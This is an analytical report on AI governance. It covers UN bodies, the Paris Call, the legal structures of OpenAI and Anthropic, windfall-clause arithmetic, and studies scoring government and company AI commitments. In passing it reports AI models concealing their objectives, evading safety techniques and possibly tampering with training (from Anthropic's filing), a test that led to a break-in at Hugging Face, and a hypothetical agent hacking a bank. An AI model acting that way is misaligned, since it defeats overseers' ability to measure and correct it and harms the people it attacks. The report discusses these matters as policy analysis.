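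The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where every country may speak. Its mandate, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will be in New York in 2027. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. The Dialogue can't pass binding rules, but attending is still useful to these countries, because a government that has never discussed AI is unlikely to negotiate well over it.

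One early result is a coalition of governments and UN agencies on children's rights, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Guterres also proposed a pledge that no company would offer AI to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN-supported network that will share AI training and expertise.

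The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reproduces Guterres's opening speech, in which he put private investment in AI infrastructure at almost half a trillion dollars in 2025. He called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison, and said he would propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. Even 1 percent of the private investment would give the fund about 5 billion dollars a year, more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. But contributions would be voluntary, which makes the money hard to secure.

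### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres made his most ambitious proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that the UN held with Barbados. He called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI's risks. According to allAfrica, it would include:

- shared safety measures, with clear standards and common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
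- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can put these into practice

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that Guterres urged states to develop the framework within a year. It would then be due in November 2027, the same month as Burnham's Manchester Compact. Because the two negotiations cover nearly the same subject, they could reinforce each other, or each could give governments a reason to wait for the other.

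A secretary-general can propose talks but can't make states hold them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to persuade an American government that rejects global governance of AI and voted against even a panel of scientists. Few of the countries keenest on a framework build frontier models. They could agree on one without the United States, but it wouldn't bind American developers unless other countries made compliance a condition of doing business there.

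Two leaders at the summit suggested conditions for companies that want to sell AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a buyer should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept common principles before gaining access to markets.

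Setting conditions on developers who want to sell AI in a country is more promising than another declaration. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation because governments held its makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A country can refuse to let an unsafe airline land, so airlines have a reason to meet the standards of the places they fly to. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so if it set a condition alone, a developer might stop selling there. A condition imposed by the EU, Brazil, India and a few dozen smaller countries would be much harder to ignore, though agreeing on it would take much longer.

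The summit produced a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of computing power. A shared pool makes sense for small states, which could never make full use of thousands of chips on their own. Nobody has yet said how many chips a basic level would require or who would buy them.

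### The Paris Call

Smaller groups of countries have moved faster than the UN. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. France did not sign, and on 9 November Macron hosted his own agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The list of signers has kept changing. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included the Japanese company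 Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November.

The signers want advanced AI to be safe, useful and "widely available to all", but the text that follows is almost entirely about safety. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that shows outsiders very little today could argue that this wording doesn't require it to show them more.

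The signers also commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment is weaker than it sounds. It has substance in the EU, where the AI Act applies, but it is easy to meet in a country that has set no standards for frontier models.

The promise on shutdown mechanisms is better. Developers commit to having ways to stop the models they control, during training and internal use as well as after public release, so the promise would apply to tests like those that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and accept that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. If they follow through, Mottley's hacked bank might be able to sue whoever is responsible.

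But the Paris Call has no deadlines, no shared limits on risk and no penalty for a signer that ignores it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement. The Call goes further than the White House Accord by committing governments as well as companies and by providing for publication of the less sensitive evaluation results. But it is weaker on outside scrutiny, because developers agreed to outside evaluation only where appropriate, while an outside audit is a standard part of the Accord's four layers.

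### The AI Opportunity Partnership

The text of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to "the undersigned" without naming them and has no date. This is a serious defect for a reader trying to hold someone to the statement, because the document does not identify who must act.

The partners aim for "mutual prosperity" and economic security. They support regulation that favours innovation, and plan to cooperate on critical minerals, energy and semiconductors. They will also explore jointly exporting their AI "stack" to partner countries, much as the American Action Plan proposed. They hope for an AI future that "serves our peoples", which means the citizens of the partner countries, though other people may gain as customers.

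Trade agreements usually promise gains to the countries that sign them, so calling the statement selfish would be too harsh. A government may also be more likely to keep a promise of cheaper chips for its own people than a promise of a better future for humanity. However, "mutual" means only that each partner gains, and the statement does not cover how a country should divide its gains.

### The Catholic account of the common good

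Catholic teaching is more demanding on this point. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops in the 1960s, described the common good as the social conditions that let groups and individuals reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. As in the philosophers' account, a higher national income cannot replace these conditions.

Two other ideas make the account more specific. One is the universal destination of goods, the belief that God meant the earth's resources for everyone, so private property is legitimate but carries a duty to others. Applied to AI, it would let a company own its model but not do whatever it likes with the gains. The other is subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should leave to families, towns and countries what they can do well themselves, and step in where they can't. A school can decide how its pupils use chatbots, but no single country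 can manage a technology whose dangers cross borders.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching that has authority for Catholics but does not legally bind any state or company.

On 30 October Pope Leo told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, above all international ones, are missing. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. Catholic World News reported the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

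The record of the OECD, UNESCO and the UN supports him on institutions, because there have been plenty of agreed principles since 2019. But he may be too optimistic about the principles. Governments agree that AI should benefit everyone partly because they haven't had to settle how much a rich country owes a poor one. An institution with a lot of money to distribute would have to settle that, and some of the agreement might then disappear.

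### Whether anyone has to share

International texts often name humanity as the beneficiary, as the Global Digital Compact, the New Delhi declaration and the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization do. National strategies usually name citizens, such as "the American people" or "all Canadians". The Paris Call mixes the two, promising AI for "all" in its first sentence and referring to progress "for our nations" in its second.

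In September, Guterres said that any government's first responsibility is to protect its own citizens, but that global coordination is also indispensable because AI's risks don't stop at borders, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He doesn't think a government has to choose between the two. That view works well for risks, since a country that prevents a dangerous model from escaping also protects its neighbours without doing anything more, but it works less well for benefits such as chips and money, which one country can't use while another is using them.

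None of these texts legally obliges a state to share AI's benefits with another country. The closest thing to such a duty is in the UN's 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Its parties must work towards this with their available resources, including through international assistance. China has ratified the covenant, but the United States has not. The covenant does not specify how much assistance countries must give, and rich countries have generally denied that it obliges them to give any particular sum.

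International law can be more exact when governments want it to be. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast must pay part of their value into an international system that shares the money among countries. The payments start at 1 percent in the sixth year of production and rise to 7 percent in the twelfth. Some developing countries are exempt. The rule has raised little or nothing so far because hardly anyone produces oil that far out. If a similar rule applied to AI, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $1.4 billion a year at the top rate.

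The developer would have a fair objection to copying the rule exactly, because nobody owned the distant seabed before the convention, whereas the developer built its model with its investors' money. But the model also learned from text that millions of people around the world wrote, mostly without payment, and people everywhere bear some of the risk if it goes wrong. Governments accepted the seabed rule in 1982, before there was much production to tax, and a similar rule for AI will become harder to agree on as the sums at stake grow.

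## What AI developers promise and what binds them

International law doesn't oblige AI companies to share what they earn, but several frontier developers have promised to serve all of humanity. OpenAI made this promise in 2018, before most governments had an AI strategy. Developers have since added safety commitments by signing the White House Accord, the EU's code of practice and the Paris Call. American company and charity law mostly determines whether anyone can hold a company to its mission.

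### How a public benefit corporation works

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that these rights push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

A public benefit corporation also exists to make a profit, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought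 him unfit to run a public forum. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, they could also have weighed the effect on public debate.

The duty is loose because the statute doesn't say how to weigh the three interests. A director fulfils it by making an informed decision without a personal stake in the outcome, as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board that studied a worrying safety report and released the model anyway would probably be safe from a lawsuit.

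Directors also owe no duty to outsiders merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. The girl in Azerbaijan can't sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity, although its stated purpose includes her. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the minimum fell from billions of dollars to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. OpenAI is still private, and at its reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, shareholders would need about $28 billion of its stock to sue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has delayed a listing until OpenAI can "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

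Suits are rare, partly because only investors may sue, and they often gain when a company neglects its public purpose. They would also struggle to prove that the board got the balance wrong. Directors seldom have to pay damages for it, so investors who win can usually hope for a court order at most. There are also few listed public benefit corporations. ABC News mentions the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic.

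The company must at least report to its shareholders every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

### OpenAI's Charter and its successor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and commits to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee managing a child's inheritance, must put someone else's interests first, and a court can remove one who doesn't. But humanity can't go to court to enforce OpenAI's duty, and the Charter is not a contract with anyone.

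In one unusually specific clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". No other leading developer has promised to stop competing under stated conditions, and doing so would address Bostrom's worry about rivals cutting corners. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough, and it has never announced that one had met the condition.

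The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it, and promises to resist the concentration of power and to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Altman wants democratic processes, not just AI companies, to settle the key decisions about AI. He also thinks governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the value AI creates, which leaves governments to divide the gains. OpenAI reserves the right to change these principles, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why it changes them.

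OpenAI has also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. Earlier versions described AI that "safely benefits humanity" without the need to make a financial return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut this to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, dropping the word "safely". Gioino (2026) reports concern that a company with profit-seeking investors will now give safety less weight. The wording matters legally because the mission is also the public benefit that the directors must balance against profit. But two state attorneys general have since made OpenAI accept safety conditions that are stricter than the old wording's "safely".

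### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise charities so that their assets keep serving the public. So when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object, and both set conditions.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds a 26 percent stake in OpenAI's commercial company and appoints and can remove all of its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

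These conditions bind OpenAI more tightly than the Charter does, because an attorney general could take the company to court for breaking them. The public still can't sue, but both attorneys general answer to voters in their own states. People elsewhere, such as in Kenya, have no such vote and would have to rely on California's interest in safe AI matching their own.

Whether the committee would use its power is less certain. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would then have to overrule that decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with no vote in the commercial company. But many of the foundation's other directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill,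 an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI's history also shows that a board's legal powers may not be enough. In November 2023, its board used its legal authority to fire Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the board had fired him because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety. A committee that halted a lucrative model would face similar pressure, with far more money at stake.

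The foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $364 billion at the company's reported valuation, more than 300 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Charity law requires the foundation to use this wealth for its mission, but it can choose how. It could spend everything on medical research in America and reasonably argue that cures benefit everyone.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

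Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The company decided that its legal form alone was too weak, because it lets directors consider the public's interests without making them answerable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect most of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised on the design, presents the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to a transformative technology.

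Control now depends on five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out for investors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
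| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders choose the other three directors through the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

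Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees now appoint their own successors for renewable one-year terms. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that they must give a board committee advance notice of an appointment. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic went public. The four trustees were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have impressive records, but none is mainly an AI safety researcher. The original five included one, Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

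The Trust can replace four directors, who can replace the chief executive, but it can't itself stop a model's release. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a model. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power to intervene.

Other shareholders could also weaken the Trust. The original design let a large enough supermajority change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, on the grounds that the arrangement was an experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust together. This gives some protection against outside investors, who may care less about the mission than employees do. It protects the public less well if the founders stray from the mission, because many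 employees' wealth depends on the company.

The company can sue the trustees if they neglect their duty, and so can a group of shareholders with a large enough, long-held stake. The public can't sue, so here too it relies on insiders to protect it.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83 each, they were worth roughly $70 billion. Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. The seven hold about 240 million shares each, so at that price they would give away about $112 billion. Neither the fund nor the pledges give any particular country or person a claim to the money.

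### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

The list of what might go wrong for investors takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That list runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

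The warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" survived from the leaked draft into the public version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes several more specific ones:

- Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or tamper with the training of later models.
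- The models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.
- AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries.

The third item especially concerns the common good. If a catastrophe cost more than Anthropic and its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and Anthropic has warned them in detail. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require some of this information, but neither requires an estimate of who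 would pay.

Mowshowitz thinks that, even to investors, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company as well as one with a great mission. That may be too harsh, since Anthropic has warned investors about the end of humanity. But a filing could be more useful if it specified what profits the company would give up, and when.

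### Meta's promise to empower individuals

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejects the idea that a few institutions should provide superintelligence for everyone's good. In his 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he bases Meta's approach on individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and a balance of power as the foundation of safety. He argues that because people disagree about what makes a good life, they should each direct a superintelligence of their own. He adds that hoping an absolute power will provide for humanity has not gone well historically.

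Zuckerberg's proposal to let people define their own good is a serious answer to the problem Berendt raised, that somebody has to define the common good. But some goods are shared, and personal agents could damage them while serving their owners well. If every job-seeker's agent sent out a thousand applications, each would be acting sensibly for its owner, but employers could no longer read them all and everyone would be worse off. Someone has to make rules for the agents, and empowering individuals doesn't determine who.

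The essay is more specific than most about what people should receive. Everyone would get a capable personal agent, a tutor and "free or affordable access", with free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power would pay through an auction, which Zuckerberg expects to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people can pay. If a hedge fund and a rural clinic wanted the same chips, the fund would probably get them, even if the clinic's patients needed them more.

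Meta has no duty to put any of this into practice. It is not a public benefit corporation, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. He argues against concentrated power but doesn't apply those arguments to his own. Consumer protection law would apply if Meta advertised a free agent and then charged for it, but Meta could withdraw the free version.

The other large developers also have broad aims and ordinary legal duties. Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its founders negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Microsoft AI promises a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people, but Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders. Musk's xAI, whose stated aim is to understand the universe, started in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit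 corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. Musk's SpaceX bought it in February 2026. How reliable a company's legal form is as a safeguard therefore depends partly on who can change it.

### The windfall clause and what companies have offered instead

The windfall clause, a contract to donate part of any extraordinary profits, would be much more exact than any of these missions. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published illustrative rates based on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

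With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company would pay 1 percent of its annual profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 20 percent of any profit above that. A company that made $500 billion would pay 1 percent of $380 billion, or $3.8 billion. One that made $3 trillion would pay 1 percent of $1,080 billion plus 20 percent of $1,800 billion, or about $371 billion. The table compares these payments with the share of profits that would belong to the two stakes set aside for public purposes if those stakes stayed the same size.

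| | Profit of $500 billion a year | Profit of $3 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | $3.8 billion | $371 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (5%) | $25 billion | $150 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation (26%) | $130 billion | $780 billion |

If the clause's payout were divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, each would get about 46 cents at the lower profit and $45 at the higher one. The companies' own stakes are worth more than the clause would pay at any profit they are likely to make soon. Anthropic's fund would be worth less than the payout only at profits above about $1.5 trillion a year, and OpenAI's foundation only at much higher profits.

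A fund or foundation that owns a stake in an AI company has to sell shares or receive dividends before it can help anyone, and its percentage may shrink when the company issues new shares. A windfall clause instead creates a debt that falls due whenever the company's profits pass a set threshold. Compliance would also be easier to check, provided the contract stopped the company from moving its profits into a subsidiary that hadn't signed.

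No frontier developer is known to have adopted a windfall clause, though OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with the foundation's shares, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The caps would have mattered most if AI had made OpenAI extremely rich, which is the situation the windfall clause is meant for.

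O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign the clause early because promising a distant, unlikely payment costs little. That argument is weakening. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, so it would already owe a little over $100 million under these rates. The sum is trivial for Alphabet, but its lawyers could no longer dismiss the clause as hypothetical.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

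In November 2026, AI leaders began to argue in public about whether people should remain in charge once AI makes better decisions than they do. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that if an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it is irrational or even unethical. They say people should likewise prefer self-driving cars to human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

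Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that handing the governance of society to AI is "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). His view is mixed on AI completing tasks such as driving, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, because automation could save many lives but some uses may need limits. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

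Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and a doctor who relies on an AI's diagnosis is not letting it govern. But a 2024 essay of his described, only as a possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if the AI derives its criteria from human values. Amodei did not address his previous remarks in his reply, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

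His rivals defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", in line with Zuckerberg's essay. Altman wants people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, calls acceptance of a handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though not everyone there welcomes it. Ball (2026) states in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that posts on his blog give their authors' views, not OpenAI's. Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, but he has backed technology to enhance the human brain. Google DeepMind stayed out of the exchange, as far as the reports show.

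Amodei replied that rivals were repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. The criticism has some merit. Zuckerberg promises agents that work around the clock on their owners' health, careers and finances, and OpenAI launched a more independent personal assistant in September. People could give up a good deal of control to such products even if nobody ever proposes handing control to AI.

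The philosophers' account of the common good gives a reason to resist handing government over to an AI, even one that would govern well. A country run by a superintelligence could have excellent hospitals and courts and still resemble the "private society", whose members don't care about their shared institutions. This argument gives patients no reason to refuse a better diagnosis from an AI, so it supports something like Amodei's distinction.

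The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September and speeds up the development of the next model. Amodei thinks limits may be needed on how autonomously AI builds its successors. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this self-improvement the core of its business plan, and concludes that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Such a limit would therefore need an agreement among rivals or a law.

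## What studies and audits find about whether such promises are kept

Companies and governments have a mixed record of keeping their past promises about AI. Academics have compared the wording of national strategies and scored companies on their voluntary commitments, while public auditors have checked what some government programmes delivered. Most of this evidence concerns documents and spending, and very little measures whether people are better off.

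### The wording of national strategies

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) closely read 14 documents from China, France, Germany and the United States, published between 2017 and 2021, to find each one's central argument. All four governments argued much the same thing: AI is an unstoppable force, international competition makes it necessary, and the future is uncertain, so national leaders must step in. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is somewhat inconsistent, because leaders can't steer something that nobody can influence.

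The governments differed more on what AI was for. France came closest to treating it as a public good, the United States linked it to American workers and free markets, and China linked it to social order. In HIIG's interview *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (2019), Katzenbach had already complained that too few people envisioned AI as a public good. A close reading can find a shared argument this way, but another reader might divide up the same 14 documents differently.

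Faveri and Bhasin (2026) later coded far more national strategies, 74 in all, for *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They read each strategy, copied out the passages that supported each code, and recorded whether the code was present or absent.

| What the strategy contains | Number of strategies (out of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
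| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without making substantive commitments. Their data are consistent with that but can't prove it, because the coding counts one sentence on ethics as much as a whole chapter and doesn't cover what governments did afterwards. A country whose courts already protect human rights may also see no need to repeat those protections in an AI strategy. The sample leaves out 11 strategies not in English and includes some countries more than once because they updated their plans.

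Results like these depend a good deal on which categories and documents researchers choose. For example, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) started with eight categories of objective from earlier research and ended up with 12. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and sorted them into four groups. Germany and Saudi Arabia fell into the same group, with a balance of themes that included ethics and regulation, so governments that treat their citizens very differently can evidently write similar strategies. Antoine and Chalmers add that the United States would have been placed elsewhere if they had used its legislative recommendations of March 2026 instead of the 2025 Action Plan.

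Superintelligence barely features in this research. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official texts from 11 countries and the EU and concluded that none of them addressed AGI. That conclusion was already a little out of date, because the European Commission had said in its AI Continent Action Plan, published a month earlier, that it expected the next generation of frontier models to be a leap towards AGI. The ten keywords they counted included "risk", "privacy" and "ethic", but not "benefit" or "superintelligence". Some counts are too small to mean much. For example, the percentages for China suggest a text of only about 2,200 words, in which "risk" appears once.

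The number of values in a text is also a poor guide to its legal force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) identified 75 concepts in six international documents, 18 of which appeared in all six. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, both legally binding, contained 59 and 30, while UNESCO's non-binding recommendation contained 49.

A more useful method would check whether a government has backed its promise with specific measures. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes scoring "societal benefit" by whether a policy identifies beneficial uses of AI, offers incentives for them, and measures the effect on society. Canada's AI for All would do fairly well on the first two criteria because it funds a health mission, but badly on the third because it gives no figures for the results.

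### How companies scored on their White House commitments

Voluntary commitments by companies are easier to check than strategies because each company has signed a list. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

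The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
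| Test models for dangers before release | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two averages for model weights because it gives the software company Palantir no points in the text but full marks in the table of results. Either average is the lowest of the eight scores. The 92 percent for marking AI-made content is too high, since half the companies made no image or audio models and most of those got full marks for having nothing to mark.

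The commitment on society's greatest challenges comes closest to a promise of public benefit. It has three indicators: supporting AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, helping students and workers benefit from AI, and helping citizens understand it. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens. Anthropic, which came second overall and was already a public benefit corporation, earned none of the three points.

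A low score doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic did nothing, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they did. A company also has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Wang and colleagues were generous in other respects. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

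The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models for dangers would have earned those points without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, a few months after signing, what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic has since set up a page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. This makes outside checking easier, though Anthropic decides what counts as a match.

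### The Seoul commitments

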